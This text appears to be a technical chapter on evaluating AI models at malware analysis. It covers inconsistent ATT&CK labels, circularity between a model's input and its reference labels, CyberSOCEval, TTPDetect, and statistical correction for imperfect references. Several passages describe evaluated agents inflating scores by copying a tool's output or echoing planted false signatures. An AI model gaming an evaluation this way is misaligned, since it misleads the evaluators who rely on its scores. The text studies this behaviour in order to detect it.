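The best evidence on how security companies apply the catalogue comes from *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* (Virkud, Inam and colleagues, USENIX Security 2024). The paper examines 2,251 detection rules from three commercial products (Carbon Black, Splunk and Elastic) and 2,195 from the community collection Sigma, all labelled with technique numbers from version 11 of the catalogue. Each commercial product covered about half of the 191 techniques, and Sigma covered 79%.

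To test consistency, researchers searched the commercial rules for named threats, such as a malware family, an attack group or a software vulnerability. They found 37 threats that appeared in the rules of at least two products. For 19 of these, no two products shared a technique, and the products agreed completely on only one threat. Across all 37 threats, products agreed on 37 of 296 technique labels, or 12.5%. Nine threats appeared in all three products, which agreed on 4 of the 141 labels for those threats.

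Those percentages exaggerate the disagreement over naming. Two companies may write rules for different behaviours of the same malware, in which case their numbers ought to differ. But Virkud and colleagues also compared rules that detect nearly the same event:

- Elastic and Splunk both look for `nslookup`, a Windows tool for looking up internet addresses, with almost identical command-line options. Elastic's rule carries T1071, which stands for communicating with the attacker's server, and Splunk's carries T1048, a form of data theft.
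- One command line sets off a rule in all three products. Elastic and Carbon Black label it as T1134, manipulating access tokens, while Splunk labels it as T1059 and T1543.
- Carbon Black has two rules for programs started by a Windows login process. Any event that triggers the narrower rule triggers the broader one too, but only the broader rule carries the number for stealing credentials.

MITRE staff suggested to Virkud and colleagues that such diversity may be a good thing. It may well be harmless to an experienced analyst who reads the rule along with its technique number. But a scoring script uses only the number, so a model could gain or lose a point depending on which company's rule supplied the label.

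The study also found that no commercial product had a rule for 53 of the 191 techniques, often because they happen away from the victim's computer, as with T1591, gathering information about the target organisation. When the model has only a file, the evaluator should drop such techniques, along with phishing, before computing recall.

#### People reading the same report

Human annotators agree with each other more than products do, but not enough to treat one person's labels as settled. In *AnnoCTR* (Lange, Müller and colleagues, 2024), two people listed the techniques in the same nine threat reports, and their lists matched with an average F1 of 54%. Lange and colleagues think this figure is probably too low because the second annotator, a security professional, had no time for extended training. It is still the most relevant figure for evaluators because they also compare two complete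 lists, the model's and the reference.

Other studies report statistics that correct for chance. Cohen's kappa is

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected from chance, so 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Krippendorff's alpha has the same interpretation. Della Penna and colleagues report an alpha of 0.70 for two people who marked passages in reports on the group APT29 and assigned a technique to each. They computed it only on passages that both had marked. In the report they use as an example, one person made 22 annotations and the other 19. Depending on how similar two passages had to be to count as the same, the pair agreed on both passage and technique in only six to nine cases. That corresponds to an F1 of 29% to 44%. Much of the disagreement was over whether a passage contained a technique at all, and the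 alpha leaves that out.

Ryan and colleagues labelled 2,076 sentences from incident reports and reached a mean kappa of 0.68 only after relabelling 981 sentences and settling disputes. Agreement stayed below their target of 0.7 for 49 of the 114 techniques. Some of the kappa values for individual techniques, whether high or low, mean little because 27 techniques occur only once in the dataset.

Reviewers can disagree even when they are only checking labels that someone else chose. In *A Structured Cyber Threat Intelligence Dataset Using STIX 2.1 Entities* (2026), two researchers judged 147 technique labels on a three-point scale and reached a weighted kappa of 0.67, a measure of agreement that penalises large disagreements more heavily.

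All these annotators read reports that already explained the behaviour. Two analysts who each start from a binary would probably agree less. Evaluators should therefore be careful with a score such as 54% against one expert's list, because a second expert might have scored about the same.

#### Software that assigns the numbers

Many evaluators use software to extract techniques from reports. Büchel and colleagues found more than 40 papers on such tools and rebuilt the 16 basic methods behind them to test them under equal conditions. Language models and trained classifiers did best when the possible techniques were known beforehand. When any technique in the catalogue could occur, an older approach based on rules and word searches beat both. They also describe a performance limit that no existing method seems able to pass, which they attribute as much to small datasets and ambiguity in the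 catalogue as to the tools.

The tools also transfer badly to new datasets. Meng and colleagues cite TTPXHunter, which reached an F1 of 92% on its developers' own dataset and an accuracy of 22.5% on an independent one. In their own test on expert-labelled sentences, GPT-5.2 without reference material had an average F1 of 35%. Newer models will read the sentences better, but no model can agree with every expert when the experts disagree.

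### Borrowing a family's techniques

MITRE's technique lists for malware families can serve as ready-made labels, but each list combines what analysts have found in different versions over several years. Measured recall is too low when the list includes techniques absent from the sample being analysed, and measured precision is too low when the AI correctly reports behaviour missing from the list.

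For their July 2026 evaluation, Qian and colleagues chose 20 Android samples for which they could verify both the malware family and its documented techniques. They ran each system three times and used version 18.0 of the ATT&CK Mobile catalogue to convert retired technique numbers to current ones. Their own system, Malaika, has agents that propose behaviours, agents that review the evidence, and a tool that searches ATT&CK. Claude Code and Codex are general coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI.

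| System | Model | Techniques named per app | Apparent precision | Apparent recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaika | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.6 | 67.6% | 24.6% |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.7 | 13.5 | 59.0% | 51.3% |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 4.9 | 56.2% | 18.8% |

Qian and colleagues conclude that Malaika is more conservative and easier to trust, while Claude Code finds more. Part of the difference comes from Malaika's design, since it stops once its reviewers have accepted five malicious findings. Judging from the totals, the families' lists averaged about 15 techniques. Malaika gave an average of 5.6 answers per app, so its recall could not have been much above 37% even if every answer had matched.

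Codex's results also varied more between runs. When it analyzed the same app twice, on average only about a fifth of the techniques listed in either run appeared in both, compared with about 60% for the other two systems.

Much of the score depends on knowing the ATT&CK catalogue. Malaika's precision fell from 68% to 32% and its recall from 25% to 16% when Qian and colleagues removed its ATT&CK search tool. The quality score for its written reports, measured on the full MalEval benchmark, fell only from 56 to 54. Malaika apparently still understood most of what the apps did but assigned the wrong technique IDs.

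#### GolfSpy

Qian and colleagues checked one sample by hand, a prayer app that is actually spyware from the Android family GolfSpy. For this comparison they gave Claude Code extra instructions for analysing Android malware. Claude Code and Malaika both found the main surveillance functions and named eight techniques on the family's list. Claude Code also named nine techniques that are not on the list, and Malaika named three, all of which count as false positives.

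| Reason for the false positive | Claude Code | Malaika | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real behaviour that the reference does not credit | 3 | 1 | The app poses as a prayer tool |
| Borderline | 1 | 0 | Spyware inside a prayer app, labelled as tampering with another app |
| Real code, wrong or weaker mechanism | 4 | 1 | Simple text scrambling, labelled as an encrypted channel |
| Inferred from a permission alone | 0 | 1 | Permission to draw over other apps, labelled as capturing input |
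| Number does not exist | 1 | 0 | T1437.002 |

Apparent precision is 8/17, or 47%, for Claude Code and 8/11, or 73%, for Malaika. If the evaluator gives full credit for the behaviours missing from the reference, it rises to 11/17 (65%) and 9/11 (82%). Further partial credit continues to narrow the gap:

| Scoring rule | Claude Code | Malaika | Malaika's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only techniques on the family's list count | 47% | 73% | 26 |
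| Leave the missing behaviours out of the calculation | 57% | 80% | 23 |
| Full credit for the missing behaviours | 65% | 82% | 17 |
| The same, plus half credit for borderline cases | 68% | 82% | 14 |
| The same, plus half credit for a wrong mechanism | 79% | 86% | 7 |

Malaika stays ahead under every scoring rule, but the size of its lead depends heavily on the rule, so the evaluator should choose one before seeing any answers. Full credit for a behaviour that a reviewer has confirmed in the code seems right, but half credit for a wrong mechanism is too generous. In one of its four errors of that kind, Claude Code took requests for access to messages, contacts and the camera as evidence that the app had gained administrator rights over the phone. Rewarding false claims like this would encourage models to label ordinary code with impressive-sounding techniques.

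One of Claude Code's three credited behaviours may be counted twice. The app uploads stolen files over the web, and Claude Code labelled this as T1437.001, a way of communicating with a server. The reference lists the upload as T1646, a form of data theft. If Claude Code also named T1646, full credit for both labels would count one behaviour twice. Without the extra credit, its precision would be 10/17, or 59%.

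Filling the gaps in the reference list also changes recall. The two systems tie against the family's original list, with eight hits each. If that list had 15 techniques, adding the four confirmed ones would give Claude Code 11 of 19 (58%) and Malaika 9 of 19 (47%). Claude Code's wider search would then give it higher recall.

The published check covers only one app, and the people who did it had built one of the two systems. Four of the twelve false positives were gaps in the reference, but twelve cases from one sample are far too few to estimate how often that happens in the other 19. The check also covers only the techniques that the systems named, so it doesn't show how many techniques on the family's list are absent from this version of GolfSpy. The app may not use some of the techniques that both systems "missed".

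## Checking that the labels are independent of the model

Missing labels usually lower a model's score, because some true claims have no label to match. When the labels and the model depend on each other, the score tends to rise instead. For example, Magpie's sandbox report includes a false keylogging signature. Suppose an evaluator takes the reference labels from the sandbox's signatures and also pastes the whole report into the model's prompt. The model would then earn a point by repeating the false claim that Magpie records keystrokes. A better model that checked the code and rejected the signature would be given a false negative.

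Circularity is a dependence between the model's answer and the reference label that raises their agreement without improving the analysis. Evaluators can easily overlook it because a high score gives them no reason to look for faults in the labels.

### Incorporation bias

Medical researchers can face the same problem when they measure the accuracy of a diagnostic test. They compare its results with a reference standard, the best available method of deciding who has the disease, but sometimes the test is itself part of that method. Suppose a panel of doctors decides which patients have heart failure by reading their complete files, which include the result of the blood test being studied. A positive result makes some doctors lean towards heart failure, so the test agrees with the panel more often than it would if the panel had never seen the result. This is called incorporation bias, and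 it usually makes a test look better than it is, both at finding sick patients and at clearing healthy ones.

Information can also flow the other way, as when a radiologist who already knows the diagnosis interprets an ambiguous scan to fit it. Researchers call this test review bias. In a malware evaluation, the model corresponds to the blood test or the scan. The evaluator has to change who writes the labels if a model helped to write them, and change what the model sees if its input contains the labels.

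The labels are less independent of the model when the two share a judgement than when they share only evidence. A log entry for a registry write is evidence, from which a model and a human expert can each draw their own conclusions. A signature that reports "keylogging" supplies a conclusion that somebody wrote in advance. Shared evidence still causes the model and the labels to miss the same behaviour. If both depend on a sandbox run with no browser open, neither will include Magpie's password theft. Their agreement is then a fair measure of whether the model interpreted the run correctly, but a poor measure of whether it identified what the code can do.

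### How labels reach the answer

#### Tags in the model's input

Sandbox reports are very long, so people who prepare input for a model tend to keep the signatures, which summarise the report, and cut the rest. *Semantic Preprocessing for LLM-based Malware Analysis* (2025) includes ATT&CK and Malware Behavior Catalog entries in the input to give models a better description of each file. That makes sense in a product, where an analyst wants the best answer from all the evidence, but an evaluation is circular if its labels come from the same entries.

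Saul, Chia and Jiang (2026), in *Trident*, downloaded reports from seven sandboxes through VirusTotal and deleted nine fields, including signature matches, ATT&CK techniques, Sigma results and verdicts. They also left out capa's output, which VirusTotal lists as if capa were a sandbox. This left Google's Gemini 3 Pro with only the recorded behaviour. It recognised 96.2% of 500 malicious files and wrongly flagged 8.8% of 500 harmless ones. A strong model can therefore do a lot without the deleted information, at least when deciding whether a file is malicious.

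#### The same tool on both sides

An agent with a reverse-engineering toolkit may well run capa. If the labels also come from capa, the agent can get a nearly perfect score by copying the output. The copying is harder to detect when the agent's version of the rules differs from the one used for the labels, because the few mismatches look like ordinary mistakes. The agent may also get capa's matches through Google's platform.

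Taking capa away from the agent would keep it from copying labels that come from capa, but the evaluation would no longer resemble real malware analysis. It is usually better to let the agent use capa and grade it on labels from another source. Either way, the evaluator should log every tool call and check which of the agent's claims were already in a tool's output.

#### Labels that a model wrote

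Drafting labels is slow, so researchers increasingly use models to do it. *An Empirical Study of Observability Limits in Advanced Software Supply Chain Attacks* (2026) used GPT-5.1 to propose ATT&CK techniques from the source code of malicious payloads. Human annotators reviewed every proposal, compared the code with the recorded steps of each attack to find techniques the model had missed, and settled disagreements by discussion. Most disagreements were about which sub-technique to choose or about code with both harmless and harmful uses.

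The search for missed techniques makes this much better than a review that only accepts or rejects the model's list. But people who start from a plausible draft tend to stay close to it. To measure the effect, an evaluator could ask an expert to label some of the samples without seeing the draft, and compare the two sets of labels.

Saul and colleagues checked 13,998 detection rules that Gemini wrote from the behaviour of 4,307 malware samples. They dropped every rule that missed its own sample, matched any harmless file in a validation set, or failed technically, which left 8,648. One discarded rule treated a change to the internet proxy settings as malicious, and it matched 158 of 7,006 harmless files. The check works because Gemini did not decide which files were harmless or malicious. However, it only shows that a rule separates malware from other software. Before a rule is used as a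 behaviour label, someone also has to confirm that the programs it matches do what its name says.

SentinelLabs's *LLMs in the SOC (Part 1)* reviews four security benchmarks and finds that all of them use language models to write questions or grade answers. These models often come from the same company as a model under test. Models with similar training may make similar mistakes, such as labelling simple text scrambling as an encrypted channel, so one model's answer can match another model's label even when both are wrong.

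#### A catalogue that lists the answers

Qian and colleagues let Malaika search ATT&CK and graded it on ATT&CK's family lists. If the search index also contained those lists, Malaika could look up the answers.

The search index that Qian and colleagues built probably doesn't show the model which techniques ATT&CK links to each malware family. They built it from ATT&CK's technique entries. MITRE's machine-readable file stores the links between families and techniques as separate records, which they don't mention indexing. But for each behaviour, the search returns the ten closest techniques with their descriptions, and a description could name a family as an example, so it would be worth searching the index for the names of the 20 families.

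The index gives Malaika the exact vocabulary of the reference, and a review step rejects any technique that the search did not return. This advantage is legitimate because Malaika still has to find the behaviour first, but the comparison would be fairer if all the systems had the same search tool.

#### Reports the model has already seen

The family lists are public, so a model may have been trained on them. Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and a set of instructions for Android malware matched 51% of the techniques on the families' lists. With the same instructions but DeepSeek-V3.2 in place of Opus, it matched 13%. Opus may be much better at reading code, or it may recognise some of the families and reproduce what it learned about them in training, and the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

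The agent's working folder may also contain earlier findings. *AI-Assisted Malware Analysis Tips* (Zeltser, 2026) advises analysts to hide previous reports and other analysis files from an agent, because it may reuse their conclusions. It also recommends describing the sample in neutral terms, because the agent may adopt a verdict implied by the wording. A folder named "magpie_stealer" or a disassembler database with renamed functions reveals as much as a short report. The fast16 benchmark avoided such leaks by withholding the public reports until stage 6.

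#### Two references with one source

Evaluators who know that a single source is weak may look for a second to confirm it. *MEVINCE* (She, 2026) uses 610 public malware reports that ATT&CK references to test a system for identifying techniques. Those suit an evaluation of how well software reads reports. But an evaluator labelling a file should not count such a report and the ATT&CK page that cites it as two confirmations of a technique, because MITRE may have taken the technique from the report.

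MITRE's web page for each technique also lists malware that used it, with links to the reports. Anyone who builds a tool from those pages should remove the examples that cite reports in the test set.

### CyberSOCEval

Several of these routes appear in *CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Meta and the security company CrowdStrike. It tests models on two tasks from security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's systems for attacks. One task has 588 questions about published threat reports, and the other, malware analysis, has 609 questions about sandbox reports.

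The researchers made the malware questions in four steps:

1. They chose common public malware that targets businesses running Windows. It falls into five categories: ransomware, information stealers, the remote-control program Remcos, programs that disable security software, and programs that remove its hooks.
2. They ran the samples in CrowdStrike's Falcon Sandbox on 32-bit Windows 7, which produced a report on each.
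3. Llama 3.2 90B, a Meta model, wrote hard multiple-choice questions about each report on up to eight topics, with correct answers that had to follow from the report. A validator model discarded invalid questions.
4. Security experts checked every question and answer and edited them where necessary.

The model under test receives the report and the question. A question can have several correct options, and the model gets credit only if it selects all of them and no others. Models from 2025 answered between 23% and 34% of the questions correctly.

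Random guessing scores far lower. A guesser who picks at random how many of the nine options to tick, and then which ones, would score 0.63% on average. Always ticking one option at random would score 4.3%, because 39% of the questions have a single correct answer.

Deason and colleagues corrected the range to 23–34% in October 2025, after a Microsoft team found a bug in the benchmark's code. Cyber Security News had reported the original range as about 15% to 28%, and the SentinelLabs review also gives the older figures. Anyone comparing published scores therefore has to check which version of the code produced them.

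#### What the questions test

CyberSOCEval tests whether a model can read a sandbox report. The model never receives the malware, so it can't find behaviour that the sandbox run missed or check a signature against the code. If a signature was wrong and the experts did not notice, the answer key may contain the error, and a model would get credit for repeating it. The score may still be useful to a security team that wants help with sandbox reports, but it is weak evidence of how well a model can reverse engineer malware.

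A knowledgeable model may be able to answer some questions without the report. For example, of the four shortened questions that Deason and colleagues print to illustrate the format, one asks which Windows function is most indicative of process injection, and another asks which security measure best prevents a program from setting itself to start automatically.

Deason and colleagues also tested whether models need the full reports, which can fill a 128,000-token context window. They cut the reports to 17 fields and shortened the signature descriptions to 50 characters. Most models scored a couple of points higher with the full reports, but no difference was statistically significant. The researchers conclude that models mainly use a subset of the data.

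The shortened reports still contained the signatures, ATT&CK techniques, malware family, threat score and verdict, as well as the file's name and hash. The result is therefore compatible both with models that reason from the recorded processes and with models that rely on the sandbox's own conclusions. Deleting the conclusions and keeping the raw events would distinguish the two explanations. The published code also filters each report before Llama writes a question. If that filter drops much the same fields as the shortening did, few questions would depend on the removed material.

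Deason and colleagues used only Llama models to generate questions, to comply with other companies' terms of use, and acknowledge that this could artificially raise the scores of Llama models. They expect the expert editing to reduce this bias but do not claim that it removes it. A simple check would be to have a different company's model write a second set of questions from the same reports and see whether the models' ranking changes.

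#### Newer scores

The newest scores come from Mayoral-Vilches (2026), in *CTO*, who tested models from the company Alias Robotics on 478 of the 609 questions.

| Model | Size in parameters | Malware questions fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, the open base model | 4 billion | 20.3% |
| alias3-micro, the same model after security training | 4 billion | 20.7% |
| alias3-mini | 30 billion | 28.2% |
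| alias3-max | 800 billion | 29.7% |

The missing questions make these scores hard to compare with the 2025 results, and the scores are weak evidence of what the strongest models of late 2026 can do. They are relevant, though, to a suggestion by Deason and colleagues that training on security data might help, since reasoning models had improved less on these questions than in mathematics and coding. Security training raised alias3-micro's score on a set of hacking exercises from 7.6% to 21.1%, but its score on the malware questions rose by only 0.4 points, which is well within chance. Alias Robotics trained it mainly for agent work, so training on sandbox reports might have had more effect.

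Newer scores are scarce partly because the prompts are long. *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025) reports results for the threat-report questions but not the malware ones, because even the shortened malware prompts run to about 32,000 tokens and the models had trained on sequences of at most 8,000.

### What the model adds: the Delft study

Even when the labels are independent, a model that reads a tool's conclusions may add nothing to them. For example, in the Delft University of Technology bachelor's thesis *LLM-Based Autonomous Agents for Dynamic Malware Analysis*, Crull (2026) gave Qwen3-4B, a small open model, reports from the CAPE sandbox and asked it whether Windows programs were malicious. The model's input consisted largely of a tool's conclusions.

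The full reports had 2 to 11 million lines, so a script reduced them to about 5,500. It kept the first three levels of the process tree, the domains the program looked up, and the signatures with their ATT&CK and Malware Behavior Catalog entries, starting with the most severe. The prompt included a warning that a signature does not prove a program is malware. The samples were 1,082 malicious files from MalwareBazaar, a public exchange for malware samples, and 762 harmless programs.

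Crull reports a recall of 73.01% and a precision of 60.91%. Malware made up 58.7% of the files, so these figures mean little without a comparison to a rule that calls every file malware.

| Method | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B with the reduced reports | 61% | 73% | 57% |
| Call every file malware | 59% | 100% | 59% |

Qwen flagged about 790 of the malicious files, but also about 507 of the harmless ones, or two in three. Its accuracy was slightly lower than that of the rule that never looks at the file. Precision also depends on the mix of files, and Crull calculates that Qwen's would have been about 28% with four times as many harmless files. Allowing Qwen to answer "inconclusive" did not help, because more correct answers than wrong ones became inconclusive.

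The thesis has no baseline that uses the signatures alone, such as a rule that flags a file when it triggers several severe ones. If such a rule did better than 57%, the model would have made the sandbox's output worse. Qwen seems to have reasoned beyond the tags, though not well. It treated ordinary events, such as loading libraries, as signs of malice, yet judged most of Microsoft's Sysinternals administration tools harmless because they asked for keyboard input.

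Crull's score is not circular, because the labels "malware" and "harmless" depend on where each file came from, not on CAPE. A score from the same input would be circular if an evaluator asked for ATT&CK techniques and graded the answers against CAPE's technique list, since the model could copy the technique IDs from the input. An evaluator therefore has to check whether the input reveals the particular labels in use.

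### Tests of independence

Each of the following tests can reveal a particular kind of dependence, but none can prove independence. Each sign of dependence also has an innocent explanation that the evaluator needs to rule out.

| Test | Warning sign | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Score the tool's own output as if it were a model's answer | The model does no better than the tool | Both are limited by the same short run or packed file |
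| Remove signatures, technique tags and verdicts from the input | The score falls sharply | The model can't find the important events in a long raw log |
| Ask the questions without the report or file | The score is well above chance | General security knowledge is enough for some questions |
| Hide earlier reports, notes and telling file names | Claims disappear | The model's answers vary from run to run |
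| Use samples first seen after the model's training cutoff | The score falls on the newer samples | Newer malware is harder, or has different labels |

#### Score the tool as a contestant

*MARS* (2026) compares a rules-only baseline with six language models on every sample, giving each method the same stored evidence. The Delft study lacks this comparison.

If the labels came from the tool, the tool automatically scores 100%, so its score doesn't measure quality. To learn whether the model improves on the tool, the evaluator needs an independent reference, such as a hand-checked subset. The claims where the model and the tool differ are the most informative. For example, a model that drops Magpie's false keylogging label and adds the screenshots has improved on the sandbox.

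*MARS* also groups near-duplicate samples, because fifty slightly different copies of one program are not fifty separate tests. It resamples whole groups 5,000 times to estimate how uncertain a difference in accuracy is. Any comparison in the table can use the same method.

#### Remove the tags

An evaluator can start by deleting the same nine fields that Saul and colleagues deleted. They should also search the remaining text for technique numbers and family names, and replace the file's name and hash. Crull anonymised the main program's name but kept the names of the processes it started, which could also identify a product.

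If the score falls, the evaluator can find out why by planting false tags. For example, the evaluator can leave a sample's real log unchanged but add a signature for screenshots that the sample never takes. The model is copying if it repeats the claim, and using the evidence if it rejects the claim or points out that no event in the log supports it.

Apart from the tags, the prompts have to be identical, because a small change in wording can shift the success rate by several points. In *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (2026), a reverse-engineering benchmark, adding one sentence about how malware cleanup is graded raised Claude Opus 5.5's success rate from 76.3% to 82.1%, but Claude Mythos 5.1's only from 53.3% to 53.9%. If other wording changes too, it could easily explain a difference of a few points after removing the tags.

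#### Ask without the report

This test takes little work because it needs no new labels. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) uses it on a public, fairly old collection of security data, running models without tools or context as a control for contamination, meaning test material that was in the training data.

On multiple-choice questions such as those in CyberSOCEval, a model's score without the report is a better baseline than the 0.63% expected from random guessing. If a model got 15% without the report and 30% with it, the report would account for only half of its score. For free-form analysis, the evaluator can give the model only the malware family's name and ask it to list the family's techniques. If the list closely matches the model's analysis of the actual file, the model may be relying on general knowledge of the family, but a correct analysis of a typical sample would also resemble that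 list. Behaviour that distinguishes this version from others in the family is better evidence that the model analysed the file, because general knowledge of the family won't include it.

#### Hide earlier work

The evaluator gives the agent a fresh machine with a neutrally named file, no notes and no internet access, then repeats the analysis with the usual files present. The evaluator needs to run each version several times because the agent's answers can vary.

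The agent's action log is often more useful than the change in the score. Zeltser recommends having the agent cite the tool output behind each finding, then confirming that the output is in the log. For agents that use threat intelligence, he also suggests checking which findings came from the sample itself. An evaluator can tag each claim as derived from the file, copied from a tool's conclusion or taken from an outside source, and report a score for each group.

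#### Use newer samples

Most published evaluations don't control for overlap with the models' training data. SentinelLabs found that the four benchmarks in its review draw on well-known collections that almost certainly appear in that data, at least in part, and that benchmark makers rarely check for this overlap systematically. CTIBench, from the Rochester Institute of Technology, is a partial exception because it compares performance on data from before and after the models' training cutoff.

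A date split has to apply to the model's training data as well as to the dataset. Saul and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro to write rules from malware that appeared up to September 2019, then tested the rules on files from the following twelve months. This is a fair test of whether old rules catch newer malware, but Gemini 3 Pro appeared years after the test files, so its training data may have included descriptions of the malware in them.

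A recent sample date doesn't show that the labels are independent of the model. A file first seen last week may belong to a family that analysts described five years ago, in which case the model may already know most of its behaviour. The safest samples belong to families first described publicly after the model's training cutoff. An agent with web access could still find those reports, so its network access has to stay off.

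A lower score on new samples may also mean that the samples are harder or that their labels are worse. Scoring capa on the same two groups helps, because capa's only knowledge of a malware family is in its rules. Suppose human experts have labelled both groups, and the model's score falls from 60% on old samples to 45% on new ones. If capa falls from 40% to 38%, added difficulty probably explains little of the model's 15-point drop, and the most likely cause is that the model remembers the old samples. If capa falls by a similar amount, the new samples are probably harder. The capa rules should date from before both groups of samples, or the older group will benefit from rules that experts wrote after studying it.

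## Scoring a model against labels that are incomplete or wrong

Even labels that are fully independent of the model can leave out most of what a sample does. The test of TTPDetect by Xuan and colleagues shows how much this changes a score.

### TTPDetect on real binaries

TTPDetect is an agent, built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that looks for ATT&CK techniques in programs without source code or function names. It works in three steps:

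1. The model gives every function a descriptive name and a short summary. It starts with functions that call no others, so it already has a summary of each called function when it reaches the caller.
2. The agent narrows down where to look. A program with 800 functions and a list of 203 techniques gives over 160,000 pairs to consider. A text-similarity search picks the functions closest to each technique's description, and the model lists the techniques that each function might plausibly show. Only pairs that both methods select go forward, which is 86% fewer than the similarity search alone selects.
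3. For each remaining pair, the model reads the surrounding functions as needed, works through a checklist for that technique and answers yes or no.

Xuan and colleagues tested the system on functions from leaked source code, for which they had labelled the right answers. Precision averaged 93% and recall averaged 94%. They also ran it on eight real malware binaries without source. It named 95 techniques, and human reviewers confirmed 83 of them, or 87%. Recall couldn't be measured on these binaries because nobody had a complete list of the techniques in them.

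Two of the eight had expert reports that listed techniques: Umbrellastand, which runs on Linux, and DamascenedPeacock, a downloader for Windows.

| Sample | Techniques in the report | Of these, named by TTPDetect | All techniques named by TTPDetect | Confirmed by reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrellastand | 3 | 3 | 15 | 14 |
| DamascenedPeacock | 4 | 3 | 15 | 13 |
| Both | 7 | 6 | 30 | 27 |

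These counts account for the difference between 20% precision against the reports and 90% after the review. Counting the one reported technique that TTPDetect missed, the two samples have at least 28 true techniques, so the reports listed at most a quarter of them.

The "overall" row of the published table mixes two counts. Its 24 techniques and 21 confirmations include only techniques missing from the reports, but its 90.0% precision is 27 out of 30. The precision for the 24 alone is 87.5%.

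The 90% precision depends on the reviewers' judgement, and Xuan and colleagues do not say who the reviewers were or whether they saw TTPDetect's reasoning before deciding. For the leaked source code, two of the researchers labelled the functions independently. If the same people reviewed the tool's claims on the real binaries and saw its explanations, they may have accepted some doubtful claims. But the gap is too large for this to explain it, because precision would still be 67% if the reviewers had wrongly accepted 7 of the 21 new techniques.

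Xuan and colleagues also edited the reference, removing techniques that belonged to other stages of the attack or that they could not observe in the file. For the downloader, the source is *DAMASCENED PEACOCK* (2025), a report from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that lists nine techniques. Four of them concern the e-mail or the program that fetches the downloader, such as that program's misleading PDF icon, so it was right to drop those. Xuan and colleagues kept four of the nine but did not say which. It would be safer to have somebody make these cuts before seeing the tool's answers.

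The report's technique table is also less complete than its text. NCSC describes the malware searching the running processes for Windows Explorer and downloading another program from its server, but the table lists neither T1057 (Process Discovery) nor T1105 (Ingress Tool Transfer). Some of the 21 "previously unreported" techniques may therefore be described in the report's text. The table also gives T1140 the name "Encrypted/Encoded File", which belongs to T1027.013. The malware both hides its text strings and decodes them when it runs, so either number is defensible, but an exact-match script accepts only one.

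### From true scores to apparent scores

An evaluator can calculate how much faulty labels change a score by treating the evaluation as a list of yes-or-no questions about whether a particular sample uses a particular technique. Let p, the prevalence, be the share of questions whose true answer is yes. The model's sensitivity s_M, or true recall, is the share of techniques present that it names, and its specificity c_M is the share of absent techniques that it leaves out. The reference has its own sensitivity s_R and specificity c_R.

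Assume for now that the errors are independent. This means that, for questions with the same true answer, a mistake by the model makes a mistake in the reference neither more nor less likely. The share of questions on which both answer yes is then

matches = p · s_M · s_R + (1 − p)(1 − c_M)(1 − c_R).

The first term counts true techniques that both include, and the second counts false ones that both include by chance. Dividing by everything the model names gives apparent precision, and dividing by everything in the reference gives apparent recall:

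apparent precision = matches / [p · s_M + (1 − p)(1 − c_M)]

apparent recall = matches / [p · s_R + (1 − p)(1 − c_R)].

The second formula comes from *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications* (Sherwin, 2022), which derives it for a medical test compared with an imperfect reference.

This example has 100 samples and 100 techniques, which makes 10,000 questions, with p = 0.10. The model has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98. The reference has a sensitivity of 0.40 and a specificity of 0.99, so it misses most techniques that are present but rarely reports one that is absent.

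| | Out of 1,000 true techniques | Out of 9,000 absent techniques | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named by the model | 800 | 180 | 980 |
| In the reference | 400 | 90 | 490 |
| In both | 320 | 2 | 322 |

The model's true precision is 800/980, or 82%, and its true recall is 80%. Its apparent precision is 322/980, or 33%, and its apparent recall is 322/490, or 66%.

The two scores fall for different reasons. With independent errors, the formula for precision simplifies to

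apparent precision = (1 − c_R) + (s_R + c_R − 1) × true precision.

Here apparent precision is 0.01 + 0.39 × true precision, so even a model that never made a false claim would score only 40%. Missing labels cause nearly all of this loss. Apparent recall falls mainly because the model correctly leaves out almost all of the 90 false labels in the reference, and the script counts each omission as a miss.

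Apparent recall also depends on how many absent techniques the evaluator includes. If the list of techniques is longer, so that the answer is yes for only 4% of the questions, the same model and reference give an apparent recall of 51% instead of 66%. Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, points out that recall can depend on prevalence when the reference is imperfect, although people often assume it does not. A different metric does not solve the problem. In Foody's simulations, a classifier no better than a coin toss could still get a fairly high Matthews correlation coefficient, which takes into account true and false positives and negatives.

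#### Working backwards

An evaluator can reverse the formulas to estimate the true scores. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, a comparison of such correction methods, gives two conditions: the reference's own sensitivity and specificity are already known, usually from an earlier validation study, and its errors are independent of the test's. Malware evaluators seldom know either. Suppose the evaluator has an apparent precision of 33%, is confident that the reference's specificity is 0.99, and has to guess its sensitivity:

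| Assumed sensitivity of the reference | Corrected precision of the model |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | 110% (impossible) |
| 0.35 | 94% |
| 0.40 | 82% |
| 0.50 | 65% |

A fairly small change in the assumed accuracy of the reference labels moves the model's score from excellent to mediocre, so the result is best reported as the whole range of scores. A medical study, *The Role of AI-Based Software BrainScan*, does this for software that reads brain scans. It recalculates the scores for a grid of plausible reference accuracies, and then for 50,000 random draws. It discards draws that give impossible results, such as negative counts, and reports the share that remains. An impossible result means that the assumed accuracy is wrong or that the errors are not independent.

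### How a copy outranks a better model

If models' errors are independent of the reference's errors and the reference is better than chance, a model with higher true precision always has higher apparent precision. Two models would therefore keep their order even against a poor reference. The order can reverse when one model's errors depend on the reference's. The extreme case is a system that runs the tool that produced the labels and repeats its output.

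| System | True precision | True recall | Apparent precision | Apparent recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model above | 82% | 80% | 33% | 66% |
| A copy of the reference | 82% | 40% | 100% | 100% |
| The copy plus 400 more true techniques | 90% | 80% | 55% | 100% |

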